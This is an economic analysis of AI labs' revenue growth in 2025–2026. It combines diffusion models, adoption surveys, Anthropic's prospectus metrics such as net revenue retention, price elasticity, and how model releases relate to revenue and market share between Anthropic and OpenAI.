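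The way researchers define a technology also affects how much growth they attribute to adoption. Fink and colleagues list cellphones, 2G, 3G and 4G as four technologies, each of which spread quickly. Someone who counted them all as "the mobile phone" would see one long period of adoption. Similarly, a firm that starts using AI in 2026 could be counted as a late adopter of the technology behind ChatGPT or an early adopter of coding agents.

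### Successive generations

Norton and Bass (1987) built a model for products that arrive in generations, which they presented in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*. Each new generation wins buyers who never wanted the old one and also takes customers from it. They tested the model on computer chips, which manufacturers buy again and again. With two generations, the second launched T years after the first, sales are

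first generation = m1 × F(t) × (1 − F(t − T))

second generation = F(t − T) × (m2 + m1 × F(t))

F is the Bass curve from earlier, and F(t − T) is zero until the second generation goes on sale. Here m1 is the first generation's eventual market, and m2 is the extra market that only the second can serve. As the second generation spreads, it takes a growing share of the first generation's customers.

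Suppose the first generation has an eventual market of 100 units a year and the second opens up another 100. The second goes on sale at the end of year 4, and both spread with the average values of p and q. The last column shows how total sales would grow if the second generation opened up a new market of 1,000 units a year instead of 100.

| End of year | First generation | Second generation | Part of the second taken from the first | Total | Growth over the year | Growth with a new market of 1,000 |
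|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 1 | 37 | 1.6x | 3.0x |
| 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 | 52 | 1.4x | 1.9x |
| 7 | 47 | 23 | 8 | 70 | 1.3x | 1.6x |

The second generation's own sales more than double in its second year on the market. But some of those sales replace purchases of the first generation. Adding the two formulas together removes the replacement altogether:

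total = m1 × F(t) + m2 × F(t − T)

In this model, total sales depend only on the size of the new market, m2, and the speed of adoption. A lab could move all its customers to a new AI model without earning more from the switch.

Even with a new market ten times the size of the old one, sales grow quickly for only one year. Sustained growth would need a series of ever larger markets, as in the earlier example of successive S-curves. If each market were ten times the last, opening one every four years instead of every two would cut long-run growth from 3.2x a year to 1.8x. Faster adoption would bring the revenue earlier but wouldn't change those rates.

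Norton and Bass assumed that customers who upgrade buy as much as before, which may not hold for AI. If a firm gives a better model longer tasks, the firm uses more tokens, and its upgrade adds to the lab's revenue. In the formula, that extra use belongs to m2.

Labs also release models so often that their adoption curves overlap. In *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations*, Mahajan and Muller (1996) used a similar model to study IBM's mainframe computers and concluded that a company should launch a new generation either as soon as it is ready or once the previous one has matured. AI labs release early because their competitors won't wait. This leaves researchers with only a few months of sales data for each model, too little to estimate its market.

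### Generative AI compared with the PC and the internet

The best comparison of AI with earlier technologies comes from a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, modelled their questions on those a government survey had asked about computers since 1984. They counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product, which was the IBM PC (August 1981) for personal computers and ChatGPT (November 2022) for generative AI. For the internet, they counted from April 1995, when the American government opened the network to commercial traffic.

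Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) found in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that 61.8% of adults used generative AI in May 2026, the latest survey wave, when the technology was three and a half years old. The table compares their results with those for earlier technologies. Its figures for the internet after five years and PCs after twelve come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024).

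| Years since launch | Generative AI | Internet | Personal computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 45% | 20% | – |
| 3 to 3.5 | 62% | – | 20% |
| 5 | – | about 40% | – |
| 7 | – | 60% | – |
| 12 | – | – | about 40% |
| 22 | – | – | 70% |

AI reached about 60% of adults in half the time the internet took, and PCs took more than twelve years. Survey error is unlikely to explain such a large lead, although the 2024 estimate for AI has since been revised from about 39% to 45%.

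The choice of launch date matters more. Counting from 1977, when three popular home computers went on sale, would make PCs look even slower to spread. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3 to developers, would make AI about six years old in May 2026 and its spread only a little faster than the internet's. The economists' date is reasonable, because hardly any ordinary people could use GPT-3 directly. But some of AI's apparent speed comes from the two years developers spent working with the technology before most people heard of it.

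Most of AI's early lead over the PC came from use outside work. In late 2024, 34% of adults used AI outside their jobs, compared with 5% who had used a computer at home in 1984, three years after the IBM PC appeared. Use at work was about the same, at 27% of workers for AI and 25% for computers. Bick and colleagues point to cost as a likely reason, since a family had to buy an expensive machine to use a PC at home, while anyone with a phone or computer could try ChatGPT for free.

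The lead has since widened at work as well. The share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares three surveys, and one of them, by Hartley and colleagues, recently found a decline in use at work. Official adoption by firms is lower than use by their staff, at about 18% of American firms at the end of 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

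Fast adoption also leaves less room for the number of users to grow. Since 62% of American adults already use AI, there would be only 1.6 times as many adult users in the US even if every adult used it. The share of adults using AI grew by about 20% a year between August 2024 and May 2026, slower than the average product in its sixth year in the Bass model.

### What adoption curves leave out

Adoption surveys count someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month the same as a programmer who runs coding agents all day, and neither has to be paying. At the start of the PC era, users or their employers had to buy a machine. The same adoption rate for AI and PCs would therefore mean very different amounts of spending.

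The labs' sales have grown much faster than the share of American adults who use AI. In the survey, that share rose from 46% in late 2024 to 58% in early 2026, or by about a quarter. Over roughly the same period, the two labs' combined run rate rose from $6.5 billion to about $55 billion, or about 8.5x. The labs also sell abroad, where user numbers may have grown faster, but much of the difference must come from customers spending more.

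There is plenty of room for people to use AI more. Nearly 90% of American AI users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. But when St. Louis Fed researchers broke each job into tasks, they found fewer than 3% where more than half of the people doing the task used AI.

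Some of this shallow use may be temporary. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users who do similar work, and the researchers think learning from experience is an important reason. Other gaps look more like limits on what AI can do or what firms can allow. Based on the work medical secretaries do, researchers had predicted that 61% of them would use AI. About 17% do, and the researchers point out that medical secretaries handle sensitive records.

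#### Estimating the ceiling

Forecasting with an adoption curve also requires a ceiling, which can't be determined from the early data. For example, a logistic curve with any ceiling above 62% can pass through both of the American survey's figures, 44.6% in August 2024 and 61.8% in May 2026. The table shows three such curves.

| Assumed ceiling, share of adults | Years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Share in August 2025 (survey: 54.5%) | Share in May 2027 |
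|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.3 | 56.1% | 66% |
| 80% | 7.8 | 55.1% | 69% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 54.5% | 71% |

The three curves have different ceilings for the share of adults who will ever use AI, and the highest and lowest ceilings are nearly a third of adults apart. For August 2025, though, the curves differ by less than two percentage points. The survey's result for that month best fits the curve with the 100% ceiling. But each early wave had about 5,000 respondents, which gives a margin of error of at least 1.4 points, nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest curves.

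The Bass model gives a different answer. In that model, the rate at which the remaining non-users adopt, p + q × F, can only rise or stay level. But 45% of adults took up AI in the 21 months after ChatGPT's launch, and only 31% of the remaining adults did in the next 21 months. The model can match that slowdown only if some of the remaining adults will never adopt, which puts the ceiling at about 73% or lower. The ceilings from two standard curves fitted to the same survey therefore differ by more than a quarter of the adult population.

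It is even harder to predict how far revenue will grow, because the labs are probably much earlier on their revenue curve and the data are worse. A product that starts out growing 4x a year and has reached 1% of its eventual market grows 3.9x in the next year, as in the logistic example at the start. If it had reached only 0.1%, and so had ten times as much room to grow, it would grow 4.0x. The difference in revenue is about 3%, much smaller than the nearly 30% that Mills's correction alone cut from OpenAI's reported run rate.

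## More customers, or more spending by each customer

The share of Americans who use AI has grown far more slowly than the labs' revenue, so the average customer must be spending much more. At constant prices, a lab's revenue could grow 12x because it had 12 times as many customers, because each customer used 12 times as much, or because three times as many customers each used four times as much. A lab eventually runs out of new customers, but spending per customer is restrained by customers' budgets rather than by a fixed limit.

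### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have recently used AI. About 18% said they had in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The share using AI rose by a little over a fifth in eight months, a pace of about 35% a year.

Suppose every other American firm started using AI and spent as much as the average current user. Revenue from American firms would multiply by

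1 / 0.22 ≈ 4.5

and could do so only once. At 4x annual growth, the labs would use up that room in 13 months.

Even 4.5x is probably too high. The Census survey counts a restaurant with five employees the same as a retailer with 100,000, and many of the biggest spenders have already signed up. Anthropic's large customers include more than half of the Fortune 500 and, according to Financial Express (2026), more than 30% of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. The firms that haven't signed up are mostly smaller and would spend less. There may be more room to grow abroad, which the survey doesn't cover.

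According to You and Bye, the labs' combined run rate rose 3.5x over roughly the same eight months, from $30 billion to $105 billion. If all of that money had come from American firms, the average firm would have been spending nearly three times as much by the end. This is only a rough guide, because much of the money came from consumers and other countries, but firms' adoption grew much too slowly to explain the rise.

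Adoption levels vary by survey. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. McKinsey asked about a more demanding use of AI than the Census Bureau did, but it surveyed large companies, which tend to adopt sooner. The share grew by about half in a year, somewhat faster than the Census figure but far slower than the labs' revenue.

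Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, counts firms that pay for AI. Its data don't include employees' use of free chatbots, and may miss Claude when a firm buys it through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Ramp's customers may also differ from American firms in general. The Census survey should include both free use and use through a cloud provider, but it doesn't measure how much a firm spends.

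In Ramp's data, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios. Some of Anthropic's new customers may already have been paying OpenAI. A firm that switches adds to one lab's revenue and subtracts from the other's, so one lab can gain customers faster than the market as a whole.

In theory, OpenAI has more room to add customers. Its 100 million paying customers are 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so it would have almost 12 times as many if all the others began paying. But OpenAI has sold subscriptions since early 2023, and most of these people have chosen not to buy one. A better model or a cheaper plan might persuade some of them.

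### What existing customers spend

Anthropic's prospectus gives a more direct measure of spending per customer. Net revenue retention compares what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then, so 100% means their total spending hasn't changed. Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September 2026. Snowflake, the data-storage company, reported about 150% when it went public, according to Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* (2026).

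OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), a finance newsletter's reading of the prospectus, reproduces Anthropic's method for measuring changes in spending by existing customers. Anthropic takes every customer that paid it at least $1 in the third quarter of 2025, adds up what those customers paid in the third quarter of 2026, and divides by what they paid in the earlier quarter. Customers who left count as paying nothing, which lowers the result. Anthropic leaves out subscribers to Claude Pro and Max, its plans for individuals, because they pay a fixed price.

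Excluding subscribers makes the figure look better, because a subscriber on a fixed plan can cancel but can't spend nine times as much without changing plan. Protos complains that investors may never learn how many Pro and Max subscribers leave.

The $1 minimum can also raise the percentage. Suppose 100 established customers each paid $1 million in the first quarter, and 1,000 firms that were only testing Claude each paid $100. A year later, the established customers pay $4 million each, half of the testers have left, and the other half pay $1 million each. Total spending has risen from $100.1 million to $900 million, so net revenue retention is about 900%. The established customers only quadrupled their spending, and the rest of the growth came from testers who behaved much like new customers.

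#### How much of the growth they explain

The figure still allows a rough split of Anthropic's growth. Its revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $16.96 billion in the same quarter of 2026, a 12.3-fold rise. If p is the share of the earlier quarter's revenue that came from Pro and Max subscribers, then existing customers other than those subscribers brought in

9 × (1 − p) × $1.38 billion

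a year later. The table shows the result for three values of p.

| Pro and Max share of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Existing customers' revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Their share of that quarter's revenue | Their share of the year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12.4B | 73% | 71% |
| 20% | $9.9B | 59% | 57% |
| 40% | $7.5B | 44% | 43% |

Usage charges made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so subscriptions of all kinds made up about 20%. If the Pro and Max share was similar a year earlier, existing customers produced somewhat more than half of the growth, and new customers and individual subscribers produced the rest.

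On that assumption, Anthropic's revenue would have grown about 7.4x even if it had won no new customers and its income from Pro and Max had stayed flat.

To quadruple again, quarterly revenue would have to reach about $68 billion by the third quarter of 2027. New customers and individual subscribers brought in about $7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if those two groups brought in twice as much a year later, existing customers would have to more than triple their spending. At Snowflake's retention of 150%, existing customers would bring in only $25 billion, and new customers and individual subscribers would have to supply $42 billion.

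### Larger and larger accounts

Anthropic's count of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. The increase includes both new customers and existing ones that spent more, such as a firm that went from $50,000 to $150,000. The count also lags changes in spending, because a firm that spent heavily in the winter and then stopped is still counted until that spending is more than twelve months old.

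Most of the increase seems to have come in 2026. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of about 1,500 such customers in 2025. If that was the year-end count, the group grew about eightfold in the next nine months. The number of customers paying more than $1 million a year nearly doubled between April and September, to more than 1,900, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). About 250 of them paid more than $10 million.

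These tiers offer another rough way to separate new customers from old ones. In September 2026 Anthropic had about 6.3 times as many customers above $100,000 as above $1 million. If spending was distributed similarly a year earlier, it then had about 5.8 times as many above $11,000 as above $100,000. If every customer's spending had grown ninefold, the number above $100,000 would have risen from 950 to about 5,500. It actually rose to 11,900, so more than half of the large customers were probably either new or growing much faster than average. This fits the earlier estimate that new and existing customers both contributed heavily.

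#### The five largest customers

Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue, or about $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). That is an average of about $1.7 billion each. OnlyCFO puts the share from the five largest customers at 21% for the third quarter alone.

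Both figures can be right, and together they show that Anthropic became less dependent on its biggest accounts. The top five customers over the nine months can't have paid more in the third quarter than that quarter's own top five, so their share of revenue fell from at least 29% in the first half to at most 21% in the third quarter. Compared with an average quarter in the first half, their spending rose by at most half, while all other customers' spending more than doubled.

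Anthropic's biggest customers also change. Two customers supplied 24% of its revenue in 2025, but neither reached 10% in the first half of 2026, when another customer supplied 11%. Each of the original two could have spent far more than in 2025 and still fallen below 10%, because Anthropic's revenue in those six months was 3.5 times its total for all of 2025.

Some of the rise in spending per customer may also come from wider adoption among the customers' own users. A software company that builds its product on Claude counts as one customer, however many people use the product. If its users increase ninefold and each sends as many requests as before, Anthropic records one existing customer spending nine times as much.

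#### Spending inside a company

A few people can account for much of a company's bill. A firm whose 1,000 users cost $75 a month each pays $75,000 a month. If 50 of them started using Claude Code as heavily as its top 5% of users, at about $1,500 a month each, the bill would nearly double to about $146,000 with no new customers or users.

Anthropic is trying to raise spending among people who don't write code. Rijo reports that in September 2026 it began merging Cowork, its agent for office work, with the Claude chat application, so that a user can ask a question and then assign a long task in the same conversation. An office worker who delegates tasks uses many more tokens than one who asks questions, although the results of office tasks are harder to check than code.

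### Prices

Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or 3%, but did little to slow its growth. If prices fell by 3% or 4% every quarter for a year, they would cut revenue by about 13%, whereas a year of growth in customers and usage at the third quarter's rate would multiply revenue more than fivefold.

Cuts in the cost of a task may matter more from the fourth quarter onwards. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, released in September, cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. Opus 5.5, which cut the cost of a task by 40%, came out only a little over a week before the end of the third quarter. To spend as much as before, a customer who moves to Opus 5.5 has to give it about 1.7 times as many tasks, and one who moves to Fable 5.1 about 1.3 times as many.

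The $600 million also leaves out the savings customers get when a model needs fewer tokens to finish the same job. They buy less usage, and the lost revenue doesn't count as a price reduction.

#### How much usage rises when prices fall

Whether lower prices raise or reduce revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity e is constant, revenue changes in proportion to

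price^(1 − e)

At an elasticity of exactly one, a price cut leaves revenue unchanged because usage rises just enough to offset it. The table shows the effect of halving the price.

| Elasticity | Usage | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 0.7x |
| 1.1 | 2.1x | 1.07x |
| 2 | 4x | 2x |

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025) estimates that short-run price elasticities of demand for language models are just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving prices would raise revenue by only 7%, and prices would have to fall about a million-fold to quadruple it.

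At Vercel, the website-building company, token use rose 59% in July 2026 while the average price fell 13.6%. If the lower price had caused all of the increase, the elasticity would be about 3.2. With an elasticity of 1.1, the lower price would explain a rise of about 17%, and a further 35% on top of that must come from other causes, such as more customers, better tools or better models.

Short-run estimates probably understate how much lower prices eventually increase usage. A firm may take a year to design a product that makes sense only because tokens have become cheap, so the added usage appears long after the price cut. Some uses also start only once the price falls below a certain level. A firm won't check every invoice with AI, for example, while doing so costs more than the errors it would catch.

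Models could still get cheaper in the capability freeze. If demand responds to price about as strongly as Demirer and colleagues estimated, cheaper models would leave the labs' revenue roughly unchanged. Lower prices would produce growth of several hundred percent only if they made large new uses worthwhile year after year.

### Whether the spending will last

Anthropic's customers could cut back quickly because many have no long-term contract, as Muppidi and Hirsch note. Anthropic warns investors that customers may spend less, choose cheaper models or move to open-source ones, according to The Tribune.

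Companies had begun to complain about their AI bills by the time Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told CNBC that concern about cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far", Axios reported. Matt Rogers, who runs the kitchen-appliance maker Mill, called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were as good.

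Axios also quoted an AI consultant who said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story is hard to believe without more evidence, because Anthropic's five largest customers spent an average of about $185 million a month each in the first nine months of 2026. If true, the mistake would have added $6.5 billion to Anthropic's run rate, about a seventh of the May figure.

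#### Returns

Customers are more likely to keep spending if AI raises their profits. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, even though many more large companies were scaling up agents. Like the small savings in Bain's survey, this could mean either that returns are weak or that the benefits come later than the bills.

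Customers have complained, but so far they haven't cut back much overall. In the quarter after the complaints, customer numbers and usage still raised Anthropic's revenue by half, before accounting for price cuts. Net revenue retention, which accounts for customers who cut spending or left, was still about 900% at the end of September. But if most customers reduced their spending while a few large ones multiplied theirs, retention could stay high and hide the problem until those few slowed down.

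Existing customers also can't keep multiplying their spending by nine. If a company spends the equivalent of 1% of its payroll on Claude, a ninefold rise would take that to 9%, and another would take it to 81%. The company could fund the first rise from its budget for software and outside contractors, but to fund the second, it would have to replace many of its employees or increase its sales substantially. Retention is therefore likely to fall as spending takes up more of customers' budgets, unless AI proves valuable enough to pay for itself.

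Many accounts are still far below that limit. A company that spends $100,000 a year on Claude spends about as much as it would on one skilled employee. A bill of that size can't be the largest expense at a firm with hundreds of staff, although OnlyCFO writes that AI has become the largest expense at every company.

#### Customers who break the rules

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers who were violating its terms of service, according to a Barron's article in Mint (2026). The article says these customers probably include other AI labs that train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. OnlyCFO attributes this revenue mainly to distillation and estimates its annual run rate at about $4 billion.

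Anthropic could lose this money by enforcing its own rules. If it had cut off all of these customers at once, revenue would have dropped by about 6%, or about two weeks' growth at the third quarter's pace. The loss would slow Anthropic's growth only briefly.

Other labs buy Claude's answers for distillation because Claude can do things their own models can't. If capabilities froze, these labs would have no new models to train, so this demand should largely disappear. It is one of the few parts of Anthropic's revenue that clearly depends on models continuing to improve, but it is too small to show how much the rest depends on that improvement.

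### Deeper adoption or better models

A customer who spends nine times as much might have rolled out the same tool to nine teams, which is diffusion and could have happened with last year's model. Or one team might be giving an agent jobs nine times as long because a newer model can finish them. Net revenue retention would be the same in both cases, and many companies will have done some of each.

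Other facts about spending have the same two explanations. A larger share of Anthropic's large customers now use both its developer platform and its own applications, either because they finished their purchasing process or because the applications became good enough to buy. The comparison with the end of 2025 is loose, because the group of large customers grew so much that most of its members in September weren't in it then. Some firms may have moved work from OpenAI's models to Claude, which would raise Anthropic's retention without increasing total spending on AI.

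Researchers could learn more from each customer's monthly spending and start date. If customers mainly need time to adopt, those who started in early 2024 and those who started in early 2025 should have increased their spending at a similar pace in their first year, and again in their second. If they respond mainly to better models, both groups' spending should have jumped in the same calendar months. New products would blur the comparison because they could also raise both groups' spending at once, and Anthropic often launches them close to a new model. The 900% figure compares one quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so it can't show when during that year the customers increased their spending.

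## Whether revenue rises when better models are released

Model versions that Anthropic released in the six months to 30 September 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to its prospectus, as quoted by OnlyCFO. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026), who writes the newsletter Exponential View, takes this as a sign that new models are "key to igniting growth".

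He may be right, but the 80% also includes customers who would have kept paying for an older model. Suppose 100 firms each pay a lab $1 million a month for its old model. The lab releases a better one at the same price, 85 firms switch to it, and no firm changes its spending. The new model then brings in 85% of revenue, but total revenue is still $100 million a month.

Growth also raises the share, whatever causes it. Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from models released before April. If those customers had kept spending the same amount on the same models, and all additional spending had gone to newer ones, the newer models' share in the third quarter would have been

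1 − 4.73 / 16.96 = 72%

The additional customers could have arrived just because their legal departments had finally approved the purchase. Since the newer models' actual share of revenue was over 80%, the older models brought in less than $3.4 billion. Customers had therefore moved or cancelled at least $1.3 billion of their first-quarter spending.

The 80% figure doesn't show how much revenue the new models added. That depends on what customers would have spent if Anthropic had released nothing after March, which is unknown. The new models added $12.2 billion a quarter if revenue would otherwise have stayed at its first-quarter level, and nothing if customers would have bought just as much of the old models.

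Customers switch to new models quickly. Ramp, the corporate-card company, estimated that 28% of its customers' spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026 went to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released at the end of May. That was more than three times the share of Sonnet 4.6, which came second in the figures, as reproduced by Willison. When customers switch this fast, a lab that releases a model every month or two would earn most of its revenue from recent models even if it weren't growing.

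OnlyCFO instead concludes that Anthropic has to keep paying for research to keep the revenue it already has, whereas a typical software company can sell a product for years after developing it. If half of Anthropic's research and development spending counted as a cost of serving customers, its gross margin in the first half of 2026 would have been about 55% instead of 85%. This argument depends on rivals continuing to improve, because if every lab stopped at once, customers would have no newer model to switch to.

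### What happens to the other models

Telling new demand apart from switching between models requires data on how use of older and rival models changed when a new one came out. The labs keep this data private, but OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models, publishes daily token counts for each one.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used the counts from 11 January to 11 April 2025 to study three releases. He chose likely competitors for each new model and checked whether their use fell as the new model's use rose.

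| Release | Use of the new model | Use of other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google, 5 February) | Quickly passed every model he compared it with | None fell |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 24 February) | Rose quickly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell; DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 25 March) | Rose quickly, but stayed below Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No obvious change |

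Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced usage of Anthropic's previous model, so an investor who saw only that the newest model had most of the usage would have overestimated the new demand. Fradkin concludes that the two Gemini models expanded the market, though he is cautious about Gemini 2.5 Pro because the early version was free.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is the clearest case of a release that expanded the market. Developers valued it because it was fast and good for its price, though it didn't lead the benchmarks. Doing familiar tasks more cheaply isn't a capability gain, so this case supports the view that cheaper and more convenient AI can bring in new demand without better abilities.

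Spending grew more slowly than token use, however. Between January and April, daily use on OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion, while daily spending rose from about $85,000 to over $200,000. Spending per million tokens fell from about $1.70 to $0.80. Fradkin valued all the tokens at April prices, so the whole decline came from customers using more of the cheaper models.

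Fradkin's method also assumes that nothing else important happened around each release, and that the release didn't bring people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. A developer who switched from buying directly from Google to using OpenRouter would look like new demand. The three releases came within seven weeks of one another, so their effects may overlap. OpenRouter's sales were only roughly 1% of the two labs' at the time. Its users lean towards programming and role-play with fictional characters, and the data leave out ChatGPT.

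He found that apps often use several models at once, which helps explain how a new model can gain users without displacing another. Two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most but also sent a lot of work to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini cost less than half as much per token and scored 73% on a coding benchmark where Claude scored 60% without its extended-thinking mode. The apps still used Claude more, so usage doesn't simply follow benchmark scores. Developers may have preferred qualities that the benchmark doesn't measure, or their tools may have worked better with Claude.

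OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens, *State of AI* (2026), also found that no single model dominates and that price alone explains little about usage. It argues that the first model to meet an important need tends to keep its users after the next jump in capability. If so, new capabilities create some new demand that lasts. OpenRouter profits when customers use many models, so it has an interest in the conclusion that none dominates.

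The study also reports that Asia's share of token use rose from about 13% to 31%, which means the factor by which use grew in Asia was about three times the factor elsewhere. Labs usually release a model in most countries at once, so the difference is probably due more to adoption, or to the appeal of cheap Chinese models, than to any one release from an American lab.

### Release dates and revenue dates

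Anthropic's revenue can also be compared with its releases. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports that revenue grew 132% in the first quarter of 2026, which implies about $2.04 billion in the previous quarter. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports that second-quarter revenue was more than 14 times higher than a year earlier. Combining that ratio with the company's total for the first half of 2025 gives rough figures for each of that year's first two quarters.

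| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Main models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | about $0.36B | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Q2 2025 | about $0.80B | 100% to 150% | Claude 4 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38B | 70% to 80% | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.04B | 48% | Opus 4.5 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73B | 132% | Opus 4.6 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56B | 144% | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96B | 47% | Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 |

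Anthropic's growth surged twice, and the first surge faded over two quarters. Its 47% growth in the third quarter of 2026, which disappointed investors, was almost exactly its growth rate just before the second surge. This looks like two S-curves, one after another, though seven data points could fit many other patterns.

It is hard to say what started either curve. Anthropic opened Claude Code to general use at about the time it released Claude 4, so the first surge came with a new product as well as new models. Opus 4.5 is a better test of a new model's effect, because Claude Code had already been on sale for about six months. Anthropic's run rate grew about 20% a month in 2025. According to company statements that Willison collected, it then rose from $9 billion at the end of the year to over $30 billion by 6 April 2026, or about 46% a month.

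Opus 4.5 also seems to have enlarged the market. The two labs' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter, and Anthropic accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. A press report quoted by Willison described a "sluggish start to the year" for OpenAI, but OpenAI's revenue didn't fall, so Anthropic can't have grown mainly by taking its existing sales. This is the strongest case of new spending on AI following the release of a better model. However, Opus 4.6 and Cowork were released in the same quarter, and sales of coding agents were already rising.

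Timing is weaker evidence for the rest of 2026 because Anthropic released models so often. Between April and September it never went more than about six weeks without releasing one, so any surge in revenue would have come soon after a release. Revenue grew fastest in the first half of the year and slowest in August and September, when Anthropic released two major models.

#### OpenAI's releases

OpenAI's revenue rose more after some releases than others. The report that Willison quotes credits the July launch of GPT-5.6 with a 35% jump in annualised revenue "in the quarter to date". Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the run rate at over $40 billion by mid-August, which implies about $30 billion at the start of July, up from $20 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue therefore grew about 7% a month in the first half of 2026, then 35% in about six weeks.

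In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, and Axios's unnamed sources first put the company's revenue run rate at nearly $70 billion. That would have been a rise of about 70% within weeks of the launch, the clearest response to a new model on record. The figure was later corrected to about $50 billion, which makes the rise at most 25%. That rise is also measured from mid-August, before Astra was on sale, so GPT-5.6 may account for part of it.

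OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, even though it had released GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2. Its revenue had jumped after one release but stalled after these two. GPT-6.1 Terra was a half-price model, so customers who switched to it may have spent less. All of these figures come from press reports, except for Friar's statement about September.

### One lab's lead and the size of the market

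A better model can raise a lab's revenue without raising anyone's total spending on AI. Suppose two labs each make $50 billion a year, one releases a better model, and customers who provide a fifth of the other's revenue switch to it. The first lab's revenue rises 20%, its rival's falls 20%, and total spending stays the same. The first lab's investors would see strong evidence that better models bring growth, but any growth in the industry as a whole would have to come from adoption.

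You and Bye add the two labs' revenue together for this reason. A lab's revenue is the market's size times the lab's share, so its growth splits into market growth and share growth. The table splits Anthropic's growth this way, counting only the two labs as the market.

| Period | Anthropic's run rate | The two labs' combined run rate | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9x | 4.7x | 15% to 30% |
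| January to August 2026 | 7.2x | 3.5x | 30% to 62% |
| August to October 2026 | 1.25x | 1.25x | 62% to 62% |

Anthropic's share of the two labs' combined revenue roughly doubled in each of the first two periods. If its share had stayed constant, it would still have grown several hundred percent a year, as fast as the two labs together. From August to October its share stopped rising, and it grew only as fast as their combined revenue.

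Anthropic's share of its combined revenue with OpenAI can't double again. Even if Anthropic took all of OpenAI's revenue, its own would be only about 1.6 times as large. The shares are approximate because Anthropic counts sales through cloud providers gross, while OpenAI counts them partly net. They also leave out Google and the Chinese labs, so a customer who switches from Google to Claude counts as market growth.

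How fast market share moves depends on how easily customers can switch. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while the difficulty of switching lasts longer. It puts Claude Code's share of business spending on AI coding at 54% and argues that companies have built the tool too deeply into their software testing and compliance work to drop it for a better model. The note, written for investors, also calls Anthropic's dependence on coding a risk, because the company would have a narrower base if that market stopped growing.

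If customers are slow to switch providers, Anthropic gained share mostly from new spending, as they chose Claude for work they hadn't given to AI before. That would fit the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's revenue kept rising while Anthropic's more than tripled.

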